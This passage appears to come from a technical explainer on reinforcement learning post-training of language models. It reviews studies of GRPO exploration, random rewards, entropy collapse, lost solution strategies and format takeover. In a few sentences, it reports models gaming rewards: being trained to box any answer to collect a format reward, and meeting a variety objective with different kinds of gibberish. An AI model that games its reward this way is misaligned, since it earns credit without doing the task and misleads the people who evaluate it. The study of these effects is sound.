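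Of these runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules in the test (a rule is a pairing such as key and chest), 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. When the games showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs learned it for most of the rules. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs did. In those runs, RL removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model gave the hammer. After two failures the key still wins about a third of the time, so it keeps receiving positive advantages. The hammer would win more often, but the models almost never tried it.

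The successful runs learned a more general behaviour than using the hammer on the chest. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one failed. A behaviour can therefore spread to situations where training never rewarded it, as long as it was rewarded in similar ones.

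Near the boundary, two runs with the same settings could end on opposite sides, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of successful groups, which can be calculated before training, predicted the odds. A group is N attempts at a problem, and it succeeds if at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If each attempt does this with probability q, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80.

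The number of groups also explains why large groups did worse on the same budget. A run of 102,400 attempts can be split into 25,600 groups of four or 400 groups of 256. Only about 5% of the chests have changed, so the hammer works in about 20 of the 400 large groups. Even if the hammer is found in all of them, that is fewer than the 35 needed for even odds. Only 1 of 10 runs with large groups learned to switch, against 9 of 10 with groups of four. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, all 10 large-group runs learned to switch.

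The same count explains the runs that had seemed unable to learn the switch. When the switch occurred in 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it on the original budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the formula had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula predicts that half of the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original budget. Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts from the base model cut the number of successful seeds from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10, because each restart discarded the progress a run had made towards its first success.

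Across 910 runs, the count remained predictive when the researchers changed the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO and the size of the model. The number of successful groups needed did vary, though, and was two to three times higher with a lower learning rate. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to these puzzles and settings. The largest model had 85 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model with 7 billion weights, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for RL.

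*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviours that the base model almost never produces. A reward for partial progress gives the answers in a group different scores even when they all fail, so fewer groups leave the model with nothing to learn from.

### Training on coin flips

The reward carried some information in all the cases so far, but some researchers have rewarded answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the result that started this work. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. It looks as if RL could strengthen a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information.

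One possible explanation is that GRPO's clipping, which limits each update, amplifies answers the model already finds likely, such as reasoning written as code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to strengthen. Another explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model from Meta. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains and random rewards made training unstable.

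Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied random rewards in more detail, using saved versions of the open model OLMo-2. They gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. Any set of flips is as likely as its opposite, which would reverse every advantage, so the pushes on each answer cancel on average. Random rewards therefore resemble drift between equal actions, because every answer has the same expected reward. The policy would not change with exact gradients, but it drifts when gradients are estimated from samples.

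Mao and colleagues trained one version of the model 32 times with random rewards on ordinary mathematics questions, and the runs drifted in different directions. Accuracy on new problems started at 20.5%. Three runs gained more than ten points, the best reaching 78%, while 15 fell to 5% or below. The average after training was 14%. If random rewards reliably strengthened the model's most common habits, runs from the same starting point should have moved in a similar direction.

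The results depended heavily on what the prompts asked for. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points and 8 collapsed. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Updates on this meaningless text changed the weights but barely affected the model's arithmetic. Random rewards seem to act on whatever behaviour the prompt brings out, and can improve or worsen it.

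The model's own state also mattered. When two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical coin flips, the later version gained more on average (4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 with another). This evidence is weaker, because only one of the six comparisons planned in advance survived a correction for multiple testing, and that comparison concerned the size of the changes, not their direction. The gains are also harder to interpret because all 15 runs that finished above 50% in the main experiment on later versions of the model scored below 50% when Mao and colleagues required the answer in the format the prompt had asked for.

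The clipping explanation does not fit these runs well. Clipping could have affected only about 0.24% of training steps in the main experiments and none in an earlier set of 55 runs, some of which still improved. *Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether the explanation holds for Qwen. But random rewards do not always concentrate a policy on behaviours that are already common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts raised the model's entropy and badly damaged its abilities.

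Early luck did not last in these experiments either. Of 96 runs on later versions of OLMo-2, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some point, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. In another test, Mao and colleagues gave the model correct rewards for the first 50 steps and coin-flip rewards for the remaining 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, then ended at 1% and 3%. Coin flips give no behaviour a lasting advantage, so further training can undo a lead that arose by chance.

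## Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers log a language model's policy entropy to see whether its choices are narrowing during training. In many runs, entropy drops steeply within the first few hundred steps. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the drop reflects learning or the loss of useful behaviours.

### Measuring entropy over a run

The training program calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position and averages it over a batch of answers. Verma writes the calculation in one line of code and advises logging the entropy from the first step. Studies average it in slightly different ways. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages within each answer first, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. *Rethinking Entropy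 Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools the tokens, so long answers count for more.

Average entropy is small even before training, because the preceding text makes most tokens nearly certain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics model from the random-reward experiments, starts at about 0.366, which is equivalent to 1.44 equally likely options per token.

Verma describes an agent that answers questions by querying a search tool. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, equivalent to going from 1.21 equally likely options per token to 1.07. Verma logged only the two endpoints, so we don't know how entropy changed between them. Nothing crashed and the dashboard looked normal, but in Verma's account, the agent kept repeating its habitual queries and phrasings. The answers in each group came to look alike and earned similar rewards, which left GRPO few differences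 to learn from.

Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy fell towards zero in all of them when nothing was done to maintain it. Averaged over the eleven runs, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94% and over 93%, so the last two thirds of training changed very little.

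### The change in entropy for one decision

The softmax explains when a single update lowers entropy. Suppose an update changes the logit of each action a by a small amount Δzₐ. The action's probability then changes by

Δpₐ = pₐ × (Δzₐ − average Δz)

where the average weights each action by its probability. Entropy is −Σ pₐ ln pₐ, and for small changes it moves by −Σ Δpₐ ln pₐ. (Differentiating also gives a second term, −Σ Δpₐ, but this is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.) Putting the first formula into the second gives

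ΔH = −Σ pₐ × (Δzₐ − average Δz) × ln pₐ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

Under the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate η times the action's advantage, so

ΔH = −η × Cov(ln p, A)

Entropy therefore falls when the actions the policy already favours are also the ones that earn more than average. It rises when a rare action turns out to be the good one, because the update then takes probability away from the favourites. The ordinary softmax update changes each logit by η × pₐ × Aₐ, which gives

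ΔH = −η × Cov(ln p, p × A)

Suppose the cleaning robot goes to the kitchen on 80% of mornings and to the hall and the workshop on 10% each. One room yields 6 grams and the other two yield 2 grams each. The table gives the initial rate of change in entropy per unit of learning rate.

| Room that yields 6 grams | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary softmax update |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (80%) | −1.33 | −0.32 |
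| Workshop (10%) | +0.67 | +0.16 |

The rise in entropy in the second row is temporary. Once the workshop becomes the robot's most likely choice, high probability and high advantage go together again and entropy falls towards zero.

The two formulas differ when actions tie. In the earlier example with two equally good rooms, the natural gradient leaves the robot choosing the kitchen 62.5% of the time and the workshop 37.5%, an entropy of 0.66. Under the ordinary update, entropy keeps falling towards zero. The first part of that fall comes from dropping a bad room, but the rest, below 0.66, does not increase the robot's reward.

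### From one decision to a whole run

Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary formula on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, treating each whole answer as one action. The covariance and the entropy lost at each step followed similar curves, both largest early on, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, which makes sense because when the model can't solve a problem, its most probable answer is no more likely than others to be right.

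At the level of tokens, the net push toward lower entropy is the small difference between two large, opposing pushes. In the first training step, covariance averaged 0.152 over the half of tokens where it was highest and 1.385 over the top 2%, but only 0.003 over all tokens. The lower half must therefore have averaged about −0.146, cancelling nearly all of the upper half's effect.

This may be why the covariance is a poor guide to any particular step. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tracked the covariance in five training set-ups and found only weak correlations with the actual change in entropy. They suspect this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while language-model training typically uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch to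 the assumption that entropy is the same across all the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each token's position, had a rank correlation with the true changes of 0.61 to 0.72 on three models, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance.

The estimate starts from the effect of raising one token's logit. If the token has probability p, raising its logit by a small amount d changes the entropy at that position by −d × p × (ln p + H), where H is the average surprise. Entropy falls if the token's own surprise, −ln p, is below H and rises if it is above. In the robot's 80/10/10 policy, H is 0.64, so strengthening the kitchen (surprise 0.22) lowers entropy and strengthening the workshop (surprise 2.30) raises it. Training on wrong answers weakens their tokens, which reverses both effects.

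| | Token less surprising than average | Token more surprising than average |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The model mostly writes tokens it finds likely, so the left-hand column has the most effect on entropy. Reinforcing right answers therefore lowers entropy overall, and penalising wrong answers raises it. Jin and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only some of its tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.884, more than twice its starting value, when they used only tokens with negative or zero advantages. Ordinary training on all tokens gave 0.018. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern.

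Learning from failure alone also raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 20.4% to 42.7%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary training.

### What speeds up the fall

Jin and colleagues also varied the training recipe. The table gives the final entropy and the average accuracy on the same five benchmarks. "Updates" is the number of times training changes the model's weights on each batch of answers before the model generates new ones.

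| Updates | Clipping limits | Training questions | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.2 (standard) | about 17,000 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.28 | about 17,000 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 4 | 0.72 to 1.2 | about 17,000 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 4 | 0.88 to 1.2 | about 17,000 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| 4 | none | about 17,000 | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | about 17,000 | 0.023 | 44.8% |
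| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | about 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 616, similar to each other | 0.024 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 616, chosen at random | 0.029 | 41.2% |

Clipping has the largest effect. Under the standard limits, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it becomes 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. A token that started above 83% can't reach that limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The upper limit therefore restricts only less likely tokens, including those whose growth would raise entropy. Hao and colleagues found that most of the tokens clipped in the first ten steps of a run had low probabilities. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 made entropy rise instead of collapse.

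The lower limit protects rare tokens in wrong answers because training stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen to 0.8 of its old value. Loosening the limit to 0.72 weakens this protection, and tightening it to 0.88 strengthens it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about both limits from theory and experiment. Part of the fall in entropy is therefore a side effect of clipping, a safeguard against large updates, and does not depend on which answers were right.

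More updates per batch made entropy fall faster with the standard limits and rise faster with the upper limit at 1.28. They also raised the reward on training questions much more than the accuracy on new ones. The same happened with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, whose accuracy on new questions fell from 26.0% with one update per batch to 21.4% with four.

The effect of narrow data is less consistent. Both sets of 616 questions left entropy far lower than the full set of 17,000 did, as one would expect if the model trains on the same few situations repeatedly. But accuracy was slightly better with the set of similar questions than with the full set, and worse with the more varied random set. On sets of 1,246 to 10,001 questions, the differences in entropy were smaller, and in one case the more varied set ended with lower entropy.

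### Entropy as the price of accuracy

Cui and colleagues proposed a simple law to connect the two curves. In their runs, accuracy R on held-out problems followed

R = b − a × e^H

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Since e^H is the equivalent number of equally likely options per token, the formula makes accuracy rise in a straight line as that number shrinks towards one. With invented values of a = 50 and b = 95, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.366 has an accuracy of about 23%. When entropy is down to 0.05, accuracy is about 42%. At zero entropy it reaches b − a, or 45%, and there is nothing left to trade. On this view, a run that has used up its entropy has hit a ceiling, and more computing power buys very little.

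For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues estimated the law's constants a and b from the first 36 training steps, then predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three RL algorithms gave the same curve, and both constants varied smoothly with model size. They concluded that the model and its training data determine the ceiling on performance. They warned that the law may not be universal, because other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

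A formula that closely fits entropy and accuracy within a run doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Both curves change quickly at first and then flatten, and a formula with two constants can relate many pairs of such curves. Testing for causation requires changing entropy separately and seeing whether accuracy changes too.

Jin and colleagues did this with an entropy bonus, a reward for staying uncertain, that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of 0.366. Entropy dipped and then hovered around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, still kept improving and ended slightly higher than in the run without the bonus, so the model didn't need to give up entropy to improve.

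Their other results help show how much entropy matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in seventeen ways with four updates per batch, changing the clipping, the weights on different tokens or the entropy bonus. Sorted by final entropy, these runs had the following averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Final entropy | Runs | Average accuracy | Questions solved at least once in 64 tries |
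|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 4 | 44.2% | 69.4% |
| 0.04 to 0.07 | 4 | 44.3% | 71.7% |
| Above 0.18 | 9 | 44.2% | 73.5% |
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |

Average accuracy was the same in all three groups, although final entropy varied sixtyfold between the lowest and highest runs. The groups differed in how many questions the model could solve at all. Runs whose entropy collapsed became much more reliable on questions the base model could sometimes solve but gained almost no new ones, as one would expect if the model had stopped trying alternatives.

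The evidence for this drawback is thin, though. Some of these benchmarks are small (each year's AIME has only 30 questions), and the pattern did not hold for the seven versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Jin and colleagues tested. The trained version with the lowest entropy, 0.028, solved the largest share of questions at least once, 58.8%, while the version with the highest entropy, 2.18, solved 57.0%.

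Outside mathematics, the relationship between entropy and accuracy varied with the task and the model. In the Qwen runs, lower entropy went with better results on a programming benchmark (rank correlation −0.89), but with worse results on a test of following instructions (+0.63). In the Llama runs, the correlation on the instruction test was −0.83. Entropy alone is evidently a poor predictor of a trained model's quality.

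Cui and colleagues have stronger evidence that collapse can hold a model back. When they restrained updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run, even after the ordinary run had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. They suggest that the larger model had more good alternatives to find. When Jin and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 43.5%, slightly below the 45.0% from ordinary training. If collapse does limit performance, the limit seems to matter most for models with a lot of unused ability.

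### Overconfidence and sameness

Jin and colleagues also found that low entropy went with worse calibration, which here means that a model gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did so before training. Afterwards, it gave both kinds of answer higher probabilities, and the gap between them had narrowed. An entropy penalty made calibration worse, and an entropy bonus improved it.

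This affects the feedback loop as well as users. Cui and colleagues interpret the large covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well founded then, so it is safe to strengthen its existing preferences. As calibration worsens, a high probability becomes weaker evidence that an answer deserves strengthening, but answers the model favoured early on can still keep their lead.

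The variety of the answers also changed. Jin and colleagues measured the share of short word sequences in a model's answers that did not repeat. During training, this share rose and fell with entropy, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama. The share measures variety of wording, which, like entropy, is a poor guide to variety of method.

The model's entropy on the wording of the questions it read also fell during training. It fell most for mathematics questions, but also for the instruction-following test, on which the model had never trained. Evidently, the weights that make the model more certain about mathematics also make it slightly more certain about other text.

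### The few tokens that matter

Average entropy over all tokens mixes decisions of very different importance. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is consistently higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Models also tend to check and correct their own work when entropy is high, and rare solutions coincide with high entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a documentation page for the model-training toolkit Swift, summarises research that calls such points forks because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

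To test how much the forks contribute, that research used RL to train models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked as well as training on every token for a model with 8 billion weights, and scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME for one with 32 billion. Training on only the other 80% gave markedly worse results. RL largely preserved the base model's overall pattern of certain and uncertain tokens, and mainly changed the entropy at the forks.

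*Making Slow Thinking Faster* found a similar imbalance in finished answers. Deleting 80% of the low-entropy steps from a model's reasoning hardly affected whether it got the right result, while deleting high-entropy or random steps seriously reduced its accuracy. So most of the text in a long answer could become completely predictable with little loss of accuracy. The result also suggests that a model needs its uncertain steps, but they may not need to stay uncertain, because a model that has learned the right choice at a step still has to make it.

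High entropy does not make a token important. A model choosing between "so" and "therefore" can have an entropy of up to 0.69, even though nothing depends on the choice. Weighting high-entropy tokens more heavily in training also does not necessarily keep their entropy high. Hao and colleagues found that entropy changes fastest where it is already high, so giving those tokens larger advantages speeds up its fall. In Jin and colleagues' test of one such method, entropy ended at 0.017, about the same as in ordinary training. Average accuracy was 45.5%, the second-best of the seventeen runs.

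These findings allow at least two explanations for the fall in the search agent's average entropy from 0.188 to 0.070. Suppose that one token in five was a fork with an entropy of 0.9 and every other token had an entropy of 0.01, which gives an average of 0.188. If the entropy of the forks then fell to 0.31, the average would be 0.070, and the agent would have gone from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally likely options at each fork to about 1.4. Alternatively, suppose that the forks had an entropy of 0.35 throughout and the other tokens started at 0.1475, which also gives an average of 0.188. If the other tokens became completely certain, the average would fall to 0.070 with no change at the forks, and the agent would have lost only uncertainty about wording.

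Rewards can help show whether a fall in entropy reflects learning or is harmful. If all the answers in a group agree and are right, the model has little to gain from more variety on that question, but if they agree and are wrong, it needs an alternative that it has stopped producing. GRPO gets no signal from either group, and average entropy may be equally low in both. Cui and colleagues' results by difficulty suggest that most of the fall in entropy comes from easy questions. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, the certainty it gains on easy questions may carry over to hard ones, where its most likely answer is still wrong.

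## Loss of alternative strategies and formats

A model can still have more than one way to solve a problem when its average token entropy is close to zero. In an example from *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), a trained model was asked ten times for the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. In three answers it cancelled powers of 3 and 5, and in seven it multiplied everything out and then simplified the fraction. Answers that used the same method were more than 95% alike, so the model had kept two methods but almost no variety in wording within each.

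*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward keeps improving while a model loses alternative methods, and that each answer looks good on its own. The loss appears only in measurements over many answers, such as their variety, the range of tasks the model can do and how well it handles reworded questions.

### Grouping answers by how they respond to training

Counting strategies requires a rule for when two answers belong to the same one. Huang and colleagues base their rule on what happens in training. For each answer i, let Uᵢ be a list with one number per weight, which gives how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log of the answer's probability. Training on another answer j, with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, changes the weights by η × Aⱼ × Uⱼ. The log-probability of answer i then changes by about

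η × Aⱼ × Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

The dot product Kᵢⱼ multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. Rewarding answer j also strengthens answer i if Kᵢⱼ is positive, and weakens it if Kᵢⱼ is negative.

Suppose a model is asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and gives three answers, two that pair the numbers off and one that writes a program. In this invented example, K is 8 between the two pairing answers and −1 between either of them and the program answer. If η × A is 0.01, rewarding one pairing answer makes the other about 8% more likely and the program answer about 1% less likely.

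Two answers belong to the same strategy if K between them is positive and training on any third answer affects both almost equally. Huang and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 5% of the largest K in the set. The full definition also requires the two answers to have exactly the same neighbours under this test, so that each answer belongs to only one strategy.

This definition doesn't refer to mathematical methods, so a further test checked whether the groups matched what a person would call a method. A separate model sorted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers to the MATH-500 problems by method. Answers that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than answers that used different methods, which had weak or negative coupling.

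### A proof that one strategy wins

Huang and colleagues proved a theorem about GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, which limit the size of updates differently. According to the theorem, after a short initial period one strategy should hold nearly all the probability for a given problem and keep it for about 1/η training steps, where η is the learning rate. At their learning rate, that is about a million steps.

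The proof tracks ν, each strategy's share of probability. ν changes at a rate of η × ν × f, which is the replicator equation again, with f as the strategy's fitness. Because all problems use the same weights, f adds up the effects of training on every problem in the dataset. A method that works almost everywhere, such as brute calculation, gains probability from rewards on many problems, so a correct but specialised method can lose probability even on the problem it suits best.

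A second theorem gives the number of strategies a model needs. If a model answers a fraction P of N problems correctly, the number of usable strategies, counted over all the problems, must be at least about

constant × m × N^(P − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had before training, and γ is the chance that an answer to one problem matches the right answer to another. When every problem has a different answer, a strategy that gives right answers also identifies the problem it belongs to, so a model that is often right must have many distinct strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removes strategies until too few remain to sustain the model's accuracy, which then collapses.

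The proof of the first theorem relies on a lemma that two strategies almost never have exactly the same average advantage. But under GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, two strategies that always reach the right answer do have exactly the same advantage. If, on every problem, all the strategies succeed equally often, the push that Huang and colleagues derive disappears, and only sampling noise can change the mixture. So the theorem applies to strategies that earn different rewards, and doesn't cover the case where a strategy wins only because it was there first.

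The two proofs also assume very different speeds of learning. In the first, the policy changes at a rate proportional to η times the square of the answer's length. With a learning rate of one millionth and answers of 1,000 tokens, this is about 1 per step, ignoring constants, so a strategy can take over quickly. In the second, the relative change in an answer's probability is only about η per step, or about 0.1% after 1,000 steps, so a strategy that started at 25% would still be at about 25%. Both proofs cover the same early period of training, so the two speeds can't both be right. The second proof uses the slow speed to show that the model still has its original mixture of strategies, which is where the factor m comes from. The theorems may therefore conflict because of their assumptions rather than anything that happens in training.

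The lower bound is also too weak to explain a cliff. Its constant times m is at most about 2, so a model with 80% accuracy on 500 problems needs about 2 × 500^0.8, or 290 strategies. Strategies for different problems count separately, so a model with only one strategy per problem has 500. The bound would require an average of more than one strategy per problem only at accuracies above about 89% for 500 problems, or above about 80% for the 30 problems of one year's AIME. Huang and colleagues report no accuracies that high, so a model could lose every alternative and still satisfy the bound. All the models they tested, with 1.7 to 72 billion weights, satisfied it, but this is weak support because the bound is so easy to meet.

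### What causes the accuracy cliffs

Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen family and Microsoft's Phi family with five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from a reference model. Under all five, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They also found that the models became harder to prompt into using distinct methods.

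This is the best evidence that the models had lost strategies, but a model that had become worse at mathematics in general would also fail such a test. One of their examples fits that explanation. A collapsed model solved the sequence problem by multiplying everything out and correctly reached 273375/703125, but then simplified it in a single step to 9/25 instead of 243/625. A model trained with their remedy used the same method, simplified in smaller steps and got the right answer. The collapsed model's method was workable and its mistake was in the simplification, although cancelling powers would have avoided the large numbers.

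Several other things could contribute to the cliffs:

- **Answers that run too long.** Huang and colleagues mention that answers after ordinary RL can go round in circles and sometimes never end. Their tests stopped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 1,024 tokens and the other models at 4,096 or 8,192, so an answer that reached the limit would usually have no result to mark.
- **The reward for format.** A wrong answer still earned 0.1 if it put the result in the required box. Suppose none of 16 answers is right and half have the box. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the boxed answers get an advantage of +1, the same as if they had been right. On problems the model can't solve, this trains it to box any answer at all.
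- **Repetition and high learning rates.** *UpSkill* (2026) describes fine-tuned versions of the reasoning model R1 that repeated one word or phrase endlessly. Some of its control models with higher learning rates had similar trouble. That study rewarded models for producing distinguishable kinds of answer, and some met the goal with different kinds of gibberish.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines another route to collapse, in training without answer keys that rewards whichever answer is most common in the group. Learning on one task changes the network's answers on others until it gives the same answer to every input. The reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy falls to chance. Higher starting entropy made this collapse more likely, and a bonus that prevented it did not restore accuracy. Huang and colleagues checked answers against the truth, so their models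 could not earn rewards for agreement alone, but tasks share weights in both cases.

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each answer in a group, they compute a list v of how the answer's log-probability responds to the model's logits. The index is

MEI = |v₁ + v₂ + ... + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + ... + |v_G|²)

The index is 1 if the G answers are unrelated and G if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the index's usual value before RL. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy.

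The alarm can go off while almost all the variety is still there. With 16 answers and lists of equal length, an MEI of 1.013 corresponds to an average similarity of less than 0.001, on a scale where identical answers score 1. The index also can't distinguish a lost strategy from other changes that make answers alike, such as endless repetition. Huang and colleagues name one exception, GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. Answers to different questions often coincide there, so their second theorem does not apply, and they say strategies can concentrate without a collapse.

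### Keeping several strategies in training

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, before training, another model writes four hints for each problem, each naming a possible method without carrying out any of it. During training, separate groups of answers start from different hints. Second, a penalty slows whichever method is growing fastest. For each method, it measures how much more likely that method's correct answers have become since before RL, turns these gains into shares with a softmax, and pushes the shares towards equality.

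For example, if one method's right answers become e (about 2.7) times as likely and the other three methods' don't change, the first method's share is 47.5% and each of the others' is 17.5%. The penalty pushes the first method down in proportion to its 22.5-point excess over 25%, and pushes each of the others up in proportion to its 7.5-point shortfall. The penalty has no effect if all four methods' right answers become more likely by the same factor.

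Mesh Learning had the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks with both Qwen models. The largest gain was on the 2026 AIME, where Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best rival method. The difference is 16 correct answers out of 120 (30 problems, four tries each). With 128 tries per problem, its lead over the best rival was 32.6 points, or roughly ten problems. Hints without the penalty gave little or no improvement, so the extra information in the hints does not explain the gains.

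This supports the view that keeping alternatives helps, whatever causes the cliffs. A control that applied the same penalty to randomly grouped answers would make the evidence stronger, because slowing the spread of fast-growing answers might stabilise training even if the groups didn't correspond to methods. Huang and colleagues also proved that the penalty preserves every strategy, but only if there is a balance point with all of them present, and they don't claim that there always is.

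### Which format wins

Most language models come with undisclosed training data, so researchers can't tell how common a strategy was before RL. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on known mixtures of datasets. Two of the datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions to mathematics problems written in code, and a third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains solutions in ordinary language. The formats are distinctive enough to recognise in the models' answers. The researchers then applied RL on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO, a policy gradient method that estimates advantages with a second network.

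In every mixture, one format took over, usually within the first pass through the training questions, but it was not always the most common or the most accurate one.

| Model | Pretraining mixture | Winner after RL | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM | No (28% against 62%) | Yes |
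| 150 million weights | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1 billion weights | All three datasets | Ordinary language | No, the rarest | No |

The softmax update can explain the first row. Suppose the common format makes up 62% of answers and is right 20% of the time, the less common one makes up 28% and is right 40% of the time, and the remaining 10% of answers are never right. The average reward is then 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.4, or about 0.24. The common format earns only 0.2, so its advantage is negative and its share shrinks from the first step. Being frequent helps a format only if its reward is above average.

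In the other two rows, the winning format started out less accurate than a rival. In the second row it was the most common format, which may have helped it. In the third row it was also the rarest, and a format that is both rarer and less accurate should not win if its accuracy stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at answering correctly in ordinary language, and that model ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same mixture. One reading is that a format can win because the model improves at it quickly during RL, even if it starts out behind. The outcome was worse in the second row. The model began with a mixture of formats similar to that in the first row, but its overall accuracy fell as it moved to the less accurate format, and fell again near the end. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of RL, but the most accurate format won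 in most of their runs.

RL also narrowed choices that did not affect reward. In a small example, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the description at the top of its code, but settled on one during RL, though both worked equally well.

The algorithm affected how far one format took over. GRPO runs also ended with one dominant format, and often briefly lost most of their accuracy before recovering. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers produced only a mild shift towards one format. A stronger penalty for departing from the base model preserved some answers in ordinary language.

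### Solving problems with many attempts

Losing a format may not matter if the remaining one solves the same problems. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts per problem. Jin and colleagues used 64.

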